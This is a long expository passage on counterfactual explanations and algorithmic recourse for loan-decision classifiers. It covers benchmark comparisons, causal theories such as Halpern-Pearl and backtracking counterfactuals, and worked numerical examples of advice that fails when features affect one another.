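Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, compared 27 methods on four datasets and four types of model, in about 200 compatible combinations, using up to 50 people with unfavourable predictions for each. They measured validity, distance from the person's own profile, the number of features changed, the time taken and, as a proxy for plausibility, the distance to the five nearest records in the training data.

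The table shows results for a neural network that predicts credit default from 20 input columns. It includes two more methods, CoGS (Virgolin and Fracaros) and CFVAE (Mahajan, Tan and Sharma). CFVAE learns to generate profiles that resemble the data.

| Method | Validity | Columns changed | Distance from the person | Distance from real records | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 38 s |
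| DiCE | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 349 s |
| FACE | 90% | 6.4 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 1.2 s |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 4.2 | 1.80 | 1.23 | 5.6 s |
| CoGS | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.5 s |
| CFVAE | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.7 s |

No method is best on every measure. CFVAE's profiles are almost indistinguishable from real records, but they change more than half of the columns. CoGS usually changes only one column, but its profiles are less typical. The 2017 method made the smallest changes but failed for 15 of the 50 people.

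That closeness is partly overstated. The reported averages are consistent with counting only successes (7.886 columns per person is 276 columns over 35 people), so a method that fails on the hardest cases looks closer than it otherwise would. Ahmed and colleagues also used the settings from the original publications or code where they could and did not tune them for each dataset, so some of the failures may come from the settings, such as a weight on validity that is too low.

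Success also depends on the type of model. The 2017 method succeeded for everyone on a linear model with the same data. CFVAE's validity on the data about criminal defendants fell from 100% with a linear model to 38% with a neural network.

In a separate test on German credit data, methods could return up to five counterfactuals per person. When the model was a neural network, DiCE's counterfactuals were about four times as far apart as those from a faster method by Leofante and Potyka, but also nearly five times as far from the person's original data. The benchmark does not show how MACE and the integer program of Ustun and colleagues compare with newer methods, because neither is among the 27 tested.

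### Properties that no method can combine

A better algorithm might improve several columns of that table at once, but some combinations of properties are logically impossible. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) list nine properties that a method for generating counterfactuals might have. They identify seven sets of these properties and prove that no method can satisfy all the properties in any one set for every classifier and every person.

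One of these sets consists of three properties: the method always returns an explanation, the explanation contains only values that the person does not already have, and those values guarantee a different decision whatever the person's other features. To see why these conflict, suppose a bank's form has two boxes, and the bank approves applicants who tick exactly one. An applicant who ticked neither would have been approved if she had ticked the first. But ticking the first box does not guarantee approval, because people who tick both are refused. No other set of new values guarantees approval either.

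Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods guarantee only that the new values change the decision if everything else about this person stays the same. The mortgage applicant's explanation is an example, because a balance of $30,000 would have been enough for her but not for someone who earns $40,000.

The same form also shows why a bank whose explanations consist of new values cannot always send the same one to everyone it refuses. For an applicant who ticked neither box, the only new values are ticked boxes, while for one who ticked both, they are unticked boxes, so no explanation fits both applicants.

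These results do not cover closeness, sparsity or plausibility. Whether those criteria conflict depends on the model and the data, and in some cases a single profile may be best on all three.

### Adversarial examples

The same search also produces adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a dog altered so slightly that people still see a dog but the model classifies it as a cat. The formula alone does not distinguish these from counterfactual explanations.

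One difference proposed in the paper on MACE is that an adversarial change is meant to be imperceptible, whereas a counterfactual explanation has to tell someone what would need to be different. This separates the two by purpose, so it doesn't help decide whether a particular search result is a good explanation.

Another test is whether the new output is correct. In their survey, Karimi and colleagues describe adversarial changes as pushing the model to a false prediction, often made with high confidence. Anyone can see that the photograph still shows a dog. But nobody knows whether a hypothetical customer with $75,000 and $30,000 would repay the loan, so the bank cannot easily apply this test.

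Designers can instead restrict the search to plausible profiles, as FACE does, on the grounds that adversarial examples often lie outside the range of normal data. This is reasonable, because a model's decisions about profiles unlike its training data rest on little evidence. But a model can be wrong about common profiles and right about rare ones, so plausibility is only a rough guide to whether a decision is correct.

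### The power to choose

When lenders in the United States refuse someone credit, they must tell that person the principal reasons. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, discuss these notices and counterfactual explanations together because both highlight a few features and leave out the rest. They argue that such explanations are useful only under assumptions that are easy to overlook.

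Designers of counterfactual explanations assume that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. But an applicant who learns that she needed a higher salary could ask for a raise, change jobs or take a second job, and the explanation does not show which of these is realistic. Designers also assume that features can be compared using only their variation in the training data. The weighted distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend compares features this way, but how much salaries vary between people is a poor measure of how hard it is for one person to earn more.

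Counterfactual explanations also assume that the features matter only for the decision in question. A better-paid job might secure the loan but leave the applicant without time to care for a parent. Finally, they assume that the model is stable, has only two outcomes and is monotonic, meaning that more of a favorable feature never makes the outcome worse. Without monotonicity, an applicant who was told to save $5,000 and saved $8,000 could be refused again.

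Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that, because several explanations are usually correct, the institution giving the explanation has largely unchecked power to choose between them. A bank could, for instance, favour explanations that encourage applicants to keep more money in its accounts. Each explanation would be true, and an applicant who saw only her own could not detect the pattern.

A company that controls the model can also manipulate which counterfactuals a search finds. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models that appear to require equally large changes from two groups of people when an auditor runs a standard search. If someone slightly alters the inputs of people in one group in a specific way, the same search finds counterfactuals that require much smaller changes from them, up to 20 times smaller in experiments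 on loan and crime data. This works because a gradient search can settle on different answers from slightly different starting points. A company could alter the inputs of favoured customers and leave them unaltered during an audit.

A search guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual, such as MACE, would be harder to deceive in this way. If a counterfactual lies close to the altered input, and the alteration is small, it also lies close to the original input. MACE would find it, or something closer, from either starting point. However, the auditor would need access to the whole model, and the model would have to be small enough for the solver to handle.

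### Several explanations and personal costs

One response to the institution's power is to give people more than one explanation. The MACE paper describes John, a borrower whose latest bill was $370 and latest payment $40. A model predicts that he will default. His alternatives include a payment of $1,448 with almost the same bill, a payment of $1,241 with no bill, and a payment of $390 with no bill and a graduate degree. He can compare these with his own circumstances, which the bank may not know.

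The bank still decides which alternatives to show. A complete list would remove most of that discretion, but it would also reveal more of the model. It would give the smallest change for every combination of features that can reverse the decision. For a linear model, the integer program of Ustun and colleagues can produce such a list.

Another response is to ask people, before the search begins, what they can change. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, let each person rule out features and rank the rest by how hard they are to change. The search then minimises a personal cost function that gives more weight to changes in the harder features.

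They tested this on partly synthetic loan data with four features that people could in principle change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The preferences were simulated, so the results do not show what real applicants would choose. One search was given complete information about how the features affect one another and accepted only plausible profiles. It found recourse for 96% of people who could change all four features, 54% of those who could change two, and 22% of those who could change one. A faster method based on neural networks found recourse for 84% of the last group, but only about a quarter of the profiles it produced were plausible.

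Rankings were less restrictive. With full causal knowledge, the search still found recourse for 96% of people. The share told to change their least preferred feature fell from 61% to between 39% and 49%, depending on how steeply the weights rose. This advice is useless to someone who ranked a feature last because she cannot change it, so Budde and colleagues recommend asking people separately which changes are impossible and which are only difficult.

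Accounting for personal limits can also reveal inequalities that an ordinary audit misses. In one simulation, Budde and colleagues assigned people a race at random and let it affect only which two features they were likely to be able to change. Race did not affect income, savings or loans, yet the plausibility of recourse and the effort it required differed between racial groups. An audit based on the assumption that everyone could change the same four features would have missed this difference.

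## Does a counterfactual explanation name a cause?

When a bank tells the mortgage applicant "with $30,000 in your account, you would have got the loan," it seems to be saying that her balance caused the refusal. Whether it did depends on what a cause is and what it takes to explain an event by citing one. The leading theories give the same answer in her case, but different answers when a bank has more than one ground to refuse an applicant. In those cases, a change that would reverse the decision can differ from the reason for it.

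### Dependence, history and intervention

Lewis built his theory of causation on counterfactuals. An event E depends causally on an event C if E would not have occurred had C not occurred, and C causes E if a chain of such dependences leads from C to E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that two decades of debate left it doubtful whether any simple analysis of this kind is adequate.

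Lewis's theory of explanation is more permissive. He argued in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, which is usually long and complicated. The history of the mortgage refusal includes the applicant's schooling, job and savings, the clerk who typed the numbers on the form, and the numbers themselves. The bank's sentence gives her information about the last step, from the form to the decision. That is enough for Lewis, who allowed that information can explain an event without identifying any of its causes.

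James Woodward's account in *Making Things Happen* (2003) relies on interventions instead of possible worlds. Roughly, X causes Y if Y would change under some intervention on X that can affect Y only through X. An explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if its causes had taken other values. The sentence about $30,000 shows this for one value of one feature, while the bank's scoring formula shows it for every salary and balance, so on Woodward's account the formula explains the same refusal much better.

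### Changing an input is an intervention

A classifier can be written as a structural causal model with a single equation:

decision := f(salary, balance)

When a clerk changes the balance field and reruns the program, nothing else on the form changes, and no hidden factor influences both the clerk's edit and the decision. This meets Woodward's condition more cleanly than most laboratory experiments. Karimi and colleagues argue more simply that features can be treated as causes of a prediction because they determine it and precede it.

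The applicant's balance is also a but-for cause of the bank's refusal. A fact is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, and the bank would have lent to her if the form had shown $30,000. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, which are lawsuits over harm. Whenever changing one feature reverses a decision, the feature's actual value is a but-for cause of that decision.

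Some researchers nevertheless deny that these explanations are causal. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reviewed counterfactual algorithms and concluded that most lack a causal formalism and produce spurious correlations. They argue that methods for explaining a trained model build approximations from correlations between features and predictions.

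The criticism that an explanation does not name a cause applies to methods that fit a simple model to a complicated one. A counterfactual search submits the changed input to the classifier itself, so if a loan classifier returns "grant", the change does produce that output. The criticism is much stronger if the question is about the target, the real outcome that the model predicts, such as repayment, because a feature can cause a prediction without causing that outcome.

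Chou and colleagues mention models that learned to detect a metal token that technicians use when taking X-rays. Such a model might predict a disease that it would not have predicted without the token. The token would then be a cause of the prediction, though it has no effect on the patient's health.

A feature may even be an effect of the target. A program could estimate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow. "If the shadow had been longer, the program would have given a greater height" is true, and the shadow's length does cause the program's estimate, but the pole's height determines the shadow's length. Similarly, a low balance might cause a bank's model to predict default whether low balances lead to default, money troubles lead to both, or the two were correlated in the training data only by chance. The explanation also doesn't show how the balance came to be low.

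### Refused rather than approved

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. Karimi and colleagues draw on the philosopher Peter Lipton, who held that explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a causal difference, which consists of a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event from the history of not-Q.

Suppose the mortgage applicant has a colleague who also earns $75,000 but has $30,000 in the bank and got a loan. She asks why the bank refused her and not him. The answer is her balance of $25,000, which contributed to her refusal and which he did not share. Her salary also contributed, but he earns the same, so it does not explain the difference. If she compares herself with an approved applicant who earns $100,000 and has $25,000 saved, the answer is her salary.

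A counterfactual explanation works in much the same way, except that the approved colleague is an imaginary version of the applicant. Lipton's account therefore explains why a refusal can have many correct explanations, since each one compares the applicant with a different approved profile.

Whether something is a cause also depends on which outcome the actual one is contrasted with. The second part of Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* describes a forest that heavy rain in April kept from burning in May, and that storms set alight in June. On their analysis, the rain caused the fire to happen in June rather than May, but it did not cause there to be a fire. Similarly, an old missed payment might cause a borrower to pay 8% interest rather than 5% without affecting whether she gets a loan.

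### Two grounds for one refusal

Suppose that another bank refuses anyone who has a low income or a past default, and that an applicant has both. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no:

refusal := low income or past default

The bank would still have refused the applicant if he had earned more, because of his default, or if he had never defaulted, because of his income. Neither his low income nor his default passes the but-for test, even though the refusal had a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The nearest counterfactual changes both facts.

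Halpern and Pearl, in the first part of *Causes and Explanations*, define causes in a way that handles such cases. They call the fact that X took the value x an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X did have the value x, and the outcome did occur.
2. The other variables divide into a set W, which may be altered, and a remainder. For some values w′ of W and some other value x′ of X:
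   - the outcome does not occur if X is set to x′ and W to w′;
   - the outcome does occur if X stays at x, even if only some of the variables in W are set to w′, and even if any of the remaining variables are held at their actual values.
3. No smaller collection of facts meets the other two conditions. (X can stand for several variables at once.)

The second condition applies the but-for test in an altered situation, then checks that the alteration alone did not produce the result. To test whether the applicant's low income is a cause, we put the past default in W and set it to 0. He would then get the loan with a higher income but not with his low income, so low income is a cause of the refusal. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the default is also a cause.

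This is the 2005 version of the definition. The 2001 original required the second check only with all of W altered, which makes no difference here. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) made a larger change to the condition by allowing other variables to be held only at their actual values. The second check then holds automatically, so the definition no longer includes it.

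On the modified definition, low income is no longer a cause by itself. Testing income alone leaves the default in place, and the bank then refuses him whatever he earns. The decision is reversed only when both facts change, so the cause is the pair. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) reaches the same result for a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started.

| Test | Low income | Past default | Both together |
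|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Not a cause | Not a cause | Passes as a pair |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Cause | Cause | Not a cause, because each alone is enough |
| Halpern, 2015 | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | Cause |

Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under his modified definition, so the verdicts differ less than they seem to. He also proved that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions, so the mortgage applicant's balance is a cause under each of them.

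The modified definition is very close to the idea of a counterfactual explanation. In a model with a single equation, freezing the other inputs does nothing, because they would have stayed the same anyway. A set of feature values is then a cause exactly when some change to those features would reverse the decision and no change to fewer of them would.

A search does not always return such a set. One of the mortgage applicant's explanations was a salary of $90,000 with a balance of $27,000. It changes two features, but a large enough change to either would have reversed the decision, so each is a cause separately. The explanation for the applicant with the default also changes two features, but for him neither change alone would have been enough. Someone who reads only the two explanations cannot tell these situations apart.

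### The reason for a decision

Each of the applicant's two problems was sufficient for refusal, because the bank refuses everyone who has it, but neither was necessary, because the other would have been enough. An adequate income and a clean record are each necessary for approval, but neither is sufficient on its own.

A change that reverses a refusal must remove every sufficient ground for it, but any one of those grounds counts as a reason for the refusal. The statement "we refused you because of your low income" could be true of this applicant, yet he would be wrong to infer that a better-paid job would get him the loan. The counterfactual explanation prevents that mistake by mentioning both facts, but he cannot tell from it that each alone was enough for a refusal.

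The order in which a program works can also affect what counts as the cause. Halpern uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. The bottle would have broken even without her throw, but most people would say that she broke it, not Billy.

A bank's program could behave like this. Suppose it looks for a past default and, only if there is none, goes on to check income:

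default check fails := past default

income check fails := low income and the default check did not fail

refusal := either check fails

When an applicant has both a past default and a low income, the default check fails and the income check never runs. Under the modified definition, we test whether the default is a cause by removing it while holding the income check at its actual value, "did not fail". The bank then lends to him, so the default is a cause. His low income is not a cause, because the default check still fails if we raise his income, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

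This program and one that checks both conditions at once make the same decision about every possible application. Their decisions therefore have identical counterfactual explanations, although the causes of this man's refusal differ. Nobody could tell which program the bank uses just by changing inputs and recording outputs.

Conversely, a change can reverse a decision without involving anything people would call the reason for it. If the bank lends to all relatives of its directors, it can truthfully tell a rejected applicant, "If your mother had been a director, you would have got the loan." The fact that she isn't a director therefore passes the but-for test. One remedy is to add information to the causal model about what is typical or normal, an approach that *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) traces back to Halpern and Pearl. The plausibility requirements in many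 search methods have a similar effect, since they rule out profiles that hardly any applicant has.

What counts as an explanation also depends on what the person asking already knows. Halpern and Pearl define an explanation as a fact that she did not already know and that would be enough to cause the outcome in every situation she considers possible where the fact holds. It must include nothing superfluous. If a bank employee knows the rule but has not seen the applicant's file, either "he had a low income" or "he had defaulted" would explain the refusal to her.

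The applicant already knows both facts, so neither explains anything to him. He needs information about the rule. Halpern and Pearl allow for this in their example of Mr Johansson, who worked with asbestos for years and has lung cancer. For someone who knows about his job, an explanation might consist of the connection between asbestos and cancer.

A counterfactual explanation usually gives this second kind of information, since it shows the applicant how the bank's model treats a profile other than his own. If the bank has recorded a default that never happened, the explanation can also alert him to what is in his file.

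### Backtracking

"If his income had been higher" leaves open how it would have become higher. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) presents this as a dilemma. In a deterministic world, the laws and the background conditions together determine everything that happens, so for anything to have gone differently, either the laws or the background conditions must have been different.

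Lewis and Pearl both keep the background conditions and change the laws, Lewis by imagining a small miracle and Pearl by replacing an equation. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation and changes the background terms instead. It is called backtracking because it follows the change back to its origins.

Suppose that the applicant with two problems once lost his job, and that this led to both of them:

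job loss := U

low income := job loss

past default := job loss

refusal := low income or past default

On the interventional reading, "if his income had been higher" means replacing the second equation and keeping the others. He would still have lost his job and defaulted, so the bank would have refused him. On the backtracking reading, all the equations continue to hold, so his income could have been higher only if he had kept his job. He would then not have defaulted either, and the bank would have lent to him.

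This has the same structure as an example in the paper, in which a court orders an execution and two riflemen fire on a captain's signal. If one of them had not fired, the prisoner would either have died from the other's shot or have lived because the court never gave the order.

Usually there are many ways to change the background, and the answer depends on which is closest to the facts. Return to the mortgage applicant and suppose that her years in work affect both her salary and her balance:

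salary := 3,000 × years + U₁

balance := 0.3 × salary + 250 × years + U₂

She has worked for ten years, so U₁ is $45,000 and U₂ is zero. Would she have got the loan with a salary of $84,000? The bank still requires a score of $225,000.

| What "if your salary had been $84,000" means | Years | Balance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the salary field on the form changes | 10 | $25,000 | $209,000 | Refuse |
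| An intervention raises her salary | 10 | $27,700 | $222,500 | Refuse |
| Backtracking: she had worked for longer | 13 | $28,450 | $226,250 | Grant |

Under backtracking, the whole raise could also come from a change in U₁, which covers things like talent and luck. The result would then match that of the intervention. If both U₁ and her years in work change, she gets the loan as long as at least $6,000 of the extra $9,000 comes from more years in work.

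To choose between these possibilities, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution to the causal model, which gives the probability of each hypothetical set of background terms u* given the actual set u. One option makes it fall with the distance between them:

P(u* | u) ∝ exp(−d(u*, u))

The calculation finds which pairs of actual and hypothetical background terms fit both the facts and the supposition, keeps the distribution over the hypothetical terms, and runs the unchanged equations on them. The distance is a modelling choice, as in the search for counterfactual explanations, but here it measures changes to background conditions instead of features.

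The 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues corresponds to the first row of the table. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that it neither backtracks nor accounts for how a change would affect the rest of the person's life. They regard interventions as the right model for advice, but think backtracking may be better for understanding or contesting a decision. They propose explaining a refusal by finding the profile the applicant would most probably have had if the bank had approved her.

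This approach tends to produce realistic profiles because it preserves the relations between features. It also requires less causal knowledge, since the calculation uses only the final values that each set of background terms produces, not the individual equations. For example, it gives the same answers whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or a background term determines both.

For the same reason, backtracking counterfactuals are poor evidence about causes. In the job-loss example, both the low income and the default pass the but-for test on the backtracking reading, though neither does on the interventional one. They pass because changing either means assuming that the job loss that caused both didn't happen. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) makes a similar point about the broken bottle. If Suzy doesn't throw either in the closest situation where Billy doesn't throw, his throw counts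 as a cause of the breakage.

According to Woodward, whom von Kügelgen and colleagues quote, backtracking suits questions about how the past would have had to differ for the present to differ, while an interventional reading suits questions about whether one thing causes another. Psychologists have found that people switch between the two in roughly this way. In one experiment, participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a supposed event, and most did not backtrack when asked about its effects.

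Backtracking may also change parts of the background that have nothing to do with making the supposition true, as *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) argues. An applicant who asks what would have happened with a higher salary might receive an answer in which some unrelated circumstance has changed as well.

### The word "counterfactual"

It may seem wrong to call the results of the ordinary search counterfactual if the search follows neither reading in the person's world. Von Kügelgen and colleagues report that Beckers criticised the 2017 proposal in 2022 for departing from the interventionist reading, and Chou and colleagues object to the missing causal formalism. Karimi and colleagues prefer another name, but they accept that both explanations and recourse recommendations are counterfactual, because each involves supposing that something in the history of the refusal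 had been different.

One could argue for reserving the word "counterfactual" for the third level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, where computing a counterfactual requires inferring unobserved background factors from the observed facts. A clerk who edits an applicant's form infers nothing about her thrift or luck, and so does not compute a structural counterfactual about her.

However, the clerk has computed a counterfactual in the bank's model. That model has no background term, so the clerk has nothing to infer. If the program drew a random number for each application, that number would be a background term. The clerk would have to reuse the applicant's original number to find out what would have happened to her. With a new number, the result would be about applicants in general.

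The word "cause" is therefore accurate for the model, but a problem arises when a sentence does not specify which system it describes. The general form given by Wachter and colleagues does, because it requires every other variable to stay the same. The short version, "with an income of £45,000 you would have been offered the loan", omits that condition. A bank could restore it by writing, "If your application had shown an income of £45,000 and had otherwise been identical, we would have offered you the loan."

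## Why can acting on a counterfactual explanation fail?

A counterfactual explanation may tell a loan applicant that the bank would have accepted her with an income of £45,000, but this may not help her decide what to do. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, gives the example of a student who fails a calculus exam after answering five of ten multiple-choice questions correctly. He would have passed if he had chosen answer A for question 3 and answer B for question 6. Knowing this is of little use if he retakes the exam next week, and he would do better to revise derivatives and integrals.

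In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi and colleagues argue that people who treat counterfactual explanations as advice jump from what would have had to be true in the past to what should be true in the future, and from there to what someone should do.

### Choosing a profile and choosing actions

The survey by Karimi and colleagues turns the applicant's two questions, about profiles and about actions, into optimisation problems. The table shows both problems, with the constraints from *Algorithmic Recourse*.

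| | Which profile? | Which actions? |
|---|---|---|
| The search varies | δ | A |
| It minimises | cost(δ; x) | cost(A; x) |
| The new profile is | x′ = x + δ | x′ = S_A(S⁻¹(x)) |
| Subject to | f(x′) ≠ f(x), x′ ∈ P, δ ∈ F | f(x′) ≠ f(x), x′ ∈ P, A ∈ F |

In both columns, x is the person's current features, x′ is the new features, and f is the classifier. The condition f(x′) ≠ f(x) means the decision must change. P is the set of plausible profiles, and F is the set of changes or actions the person could carry out. The cost measures the effort involved.

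On the left, δ lists the amount to add to each feature, with zero for features that stay the same. On the right, A is a set of interventions, such as do(salary := $85,000).

S stands for the equations of a structural causal model of the person's world, which compute her features from background terms. S⁻¹ recovers the background terms from her features, and S_A is the same set of equations after the interventions in A. The formula S_A(S⁻¹(x)) therefore combines the three steps of abduction, action and prediction. Karimi and colleagues assume that each profile corresponds to exactly one set of background terms, and that no hidden factor affects more than one feature.

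Beretta compares the first problem to sending a mountaineer to the nearest refuge in a straight line, and the second to planning a route with a topographic map. Someone with the map may choose a different refuge, because the nearest one could lie across a ravine.

The second problem can be much harder to solve. The search has to choose which features to act on and how far to move them, and with 20 features there are more than a million possible sets to act on. The problem becomes easier if all the equations are linear and each action adds an amount to a feature, because the effects of separate actions add up. Karimi and colleagues solved their own examples by extending MACE, the solver-based method that finds nearest counterfactuals. But most methods in their survey address only the first problem, since the second requires S.

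### Two hidden assumptions

According to Karimi and colleagues, using a solution to the first problem as advice requires two assumptions. The first is that the differences in δ are the actions to take, and that taking them leads to the profile x′. The second is that a larger distance between profiles means more effort.

The first assumption holds if no feature affects any other, or if the person changes some features and keeps all the others fixed. The mortgage applicant could get a raise, for example, and keep her savings the same by spending the part of the raise she would normally have saved. But keeping a feature fixed can also take effort, which the cost of δ leaves out because that feature's entry in δ is zero.

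The second assumption can fail even for a single feature. A raise of $700 a month is the same distance for someone who earns $8,000 a month as for someone who earns $1,200, but the second person would probably find it much harder to get. Saving $500 is also harder than spending it, although the distance is the same.

Causal connections between features add another difficulty, because changing one feature can change others without further effort. If the applicant earns $10,000 more and saves $3,000 of it out of habit, her income and savings change by a total of $13,000, but she only had to work for the raise.

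A person can also make more effort than necessary and still achieve nothing. In an example from the survey, one person takes too much medicine for a headache and still has it, while another takes the correct dose and recovers.

### When the promised profile does not appear

Proposition 3.1 in *Algorithmic Recourse* states when the first assumption is safe. A person who changes exactly the features that the explanation lists will in general end up with the promised profile only if those features have no causal descendants, which are other features that they affect directly or indirectly. Descendants that the person also sets herself do not count.

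The proof compares each feature's promised value with the value that the causal model gives it. The features she sets take their promised values by definition. If background terms enter the equations by addition, every other feature i takes the value

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + gᵢ(new values of its direct causes) − gᵢ(old values of its direct causes)

where gᵢ is the part of the equation that depends on those causes. If feature i is not a descendant of anything she changed, its direct causes have kept their old values. The two g terms cancel, and the feature stays at xᵢ, as promised. If it is a descendant, at least one of its direct causes has generally changed, so the two terms differ and the feature moves. "In general" excludes special cases, such as an equation that is flat over the relevant range.

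The mortgage applicant's two simplest explanations differ in this respect. One was a balance of $30,000 with her present salary of $75,000. No other variable in the model depends on her balance, so if a relative gives her $5,000, she will have exactly that profile.

The other was a salary of $100,000 with her present balance of $25,000. Her balance depends on her salary, so after such a raise it would be

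25,000 + 0.3 × 100,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $32,500

Her score would be $262,500, above the $225,000 threshold. She would get the loan, but the bank would have led her to seek a $25,000 raise when a $10,000 raise was enough.

An applicant can therefore miss the promised profile and still get the loan. Here the side effect helped her, but in other cases it works against the applicant, and the advice can then fail.

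Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that grants a loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1, in standardised units. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so he is 0.5 short. If spending stayed the same, a raise of 0.5 would be enough. But suppose that he spends a share α of any extra income. A raise of r then widens the gap by only (1 − α)r, so he needs

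r = 0.5 / (1 − α)

If he spends half of each extra dollar, he needs a raise of 1, twice what the explanation suggests. If he spends 80%, he needs 2.5. If he spends all of it or more, no raise will get him the loan.

Karimi and colleagues give an example in which a farming team wants a better rice yield and can choose where to plant. A counterfactual explanation might recommend a higher field. If the temperature drops by 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, the crop will also be colder, and the predicted yield may not improve.

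### Why minimal interventions never cost more

By Proposition 4.1, if acting on a counterfactual explanation succeeds, the lowest-cost set of interventions costs no more than that action.

The second problem is to find the lowest-cost action in F that reverses the decision. Acting on the explanation is one of the actions in F, and by assumption it reverses the decision, so the solution to the second problem cannot cost more than acting on the explanation.

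This result depends on a correct causal model and on using the same cost function and the same limits on what the person can do. It also applies only to advice that works. The applicant who spends half of any extra income needs a larger raise than the one given in his counterfactual explanation, so an accurate recommendation would have a higher cost than the inaccurate one.

Karimi and colleagues calculate the costs for the mortgage applicant with the following measure:

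cost = Σ |δᵢ| / Rᵢ

The sum covers only the features that the person acts on, and Rᵢ is the range of feature i in the population. The nearest counterfactual requires $5,000 more in the bank, while the causal method recommends a salary increase of $10,000. The paper reports that, measured by this sum, the salary increase is about half as large as the increase in savings.

Measured in dollars, the order would be reversed. The salary option counts as the smaller change here because salaries in the simulated population vary three to four times as much as balances, so each dollar of salary counts for less. An applicant with a generous relative and a strict employer would still find the $5,000 easier to get. The proposition guarantees the smallest change only under the chosen measure, which may not match her actual effort.

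Either option would work for her, so this example is about unnecessary effort. In the next example, a man follows the advice exactly and still does not get his loan.

### A new job and a second refusal

Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and length of employment, a case that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that the lender requires

income + $10,000 × years in post ≥ $130,000

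An applicant earns $80,000 and has been in his post for four years, so his score is $120,000. The lender tells him that he would have got the loan with an income of $90,000. He takes a job that pays $90,000 and reapplies. His years in post have gone back to zero, so his score is now $90,000 and the lender refuses him again. His shortfall has grown from $10,000 to $40,000.

| What happens | Income | Years in post | Score | Decision |
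|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | $80,000 | 4 | $120,000 | Refuse |
| Only the income field changes | $90,000 | 4 | $130,000 | Grant |
| He changes jobs | $90,000 | 0 | $90,000 | Refuse |
| He stays six months and gets a $5,000 raise | $85,000 | 4.5 | $130,000 | Grant |
| He stays a year without a raise | $80,000 | 5 | $130,000 | Grant |

The lender's explanation was correct, as the second row shows, but the applicant would have done better to stay where he was. Barocas and colleagues point out that waiting for a raise increases both features, so the raise can be smaller than the explanation suggests. They add that if someone could qualify just by waiting six months, spending those months on gruelling work for a raise would not help them get the loan.

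Proposition 3.1 does not obviously rule out this failure. A causal model that contains only income and years in post need not have an arrow from income to years, because a raise from his present employer would not change his years in post. Income then has no descendants, and do(income := $90,000) produces exactly the promised profile.

But changing jobs is a different intervention, which sets his income to $90,000 and his years in post to zero at the same time. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume each real action corresponds to an intervention on one variable, and they mention finding a higher-paying job as an exception. An action that is meant to change one variable but also changes another is known as a fat-hand intervention. Karimi and colleagues leave such interventions for later work.

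One solution is to add his employer to the causal model as a variable that affects both income and years in post. Changing jobs is then an intervention on the employer, and the model predicts both effects. But the lender's classifier does not take the employer as an input, so a search that only changes the classifier's inputs could not show whether changing employer would help or hurt his application.

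Whoever builds the model must also anticipate these constraints. Barocas and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify them all beforehand, since the actions that would change a feature are not always obvious.

### Hard and additive interventions

The interventions described so far are mostly hard ones, which replace a variable's equation with a fixed value. This suits a randomised trial, in which researchers want to cut a treatment off from its usual influences. People acting in their own lives often leave those influences in place.

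For example, the mortgage applicant might borrow money from her family and keep saving 30% of her salary. Karimi and colleagues represent this as an additive intervention, which adds an amount to the variable and keeps its equation. In the notation used above, the two forms are:

Hard: xᵢ′ = xᵢ + δᵢ

Additive: xᵢ′ = xᵢ + δᵢ + gᵢ(new values of its direct causes) − gᵢ(old values of its direct causes)

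Hard and additive interventions give the same result if the variable's direct causes stay the same, but their results can differ when several actions are combined. Suppose the applicant gets a raise of $5,000 and her family gives her $2,500. A hard intervention sets her balance to $27,500, so her score is 80,000 + 5 × 27,500 = $217,500 and the bank refuses her. Under an additive intervention, she also saves $1,500 of the raise. Her balance is then $29,000 and her score is exactly $225,000, so she gets the loan.

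A person cannot always choose between an additive and a hard intervention. An insulin injection adds to the insulin already in a patient's blood without switching off the body's own regulation, so it can only be additive. An amputation can only be hard. The rice farmers do have a choice, because they could build a climate-controlled greenhouse to cancel the effect of elevation on temperature.

Whoever sets up the search has to decide beforehand whether to intervene on each variable by setting it to a constant or by adding an amount to its current value. Budde and colleagues set each chosen feature to a constant. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, use additive interventions in a linear model and also consider whether the actions make an applicant more likely to repay.

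### Three kinds of feature

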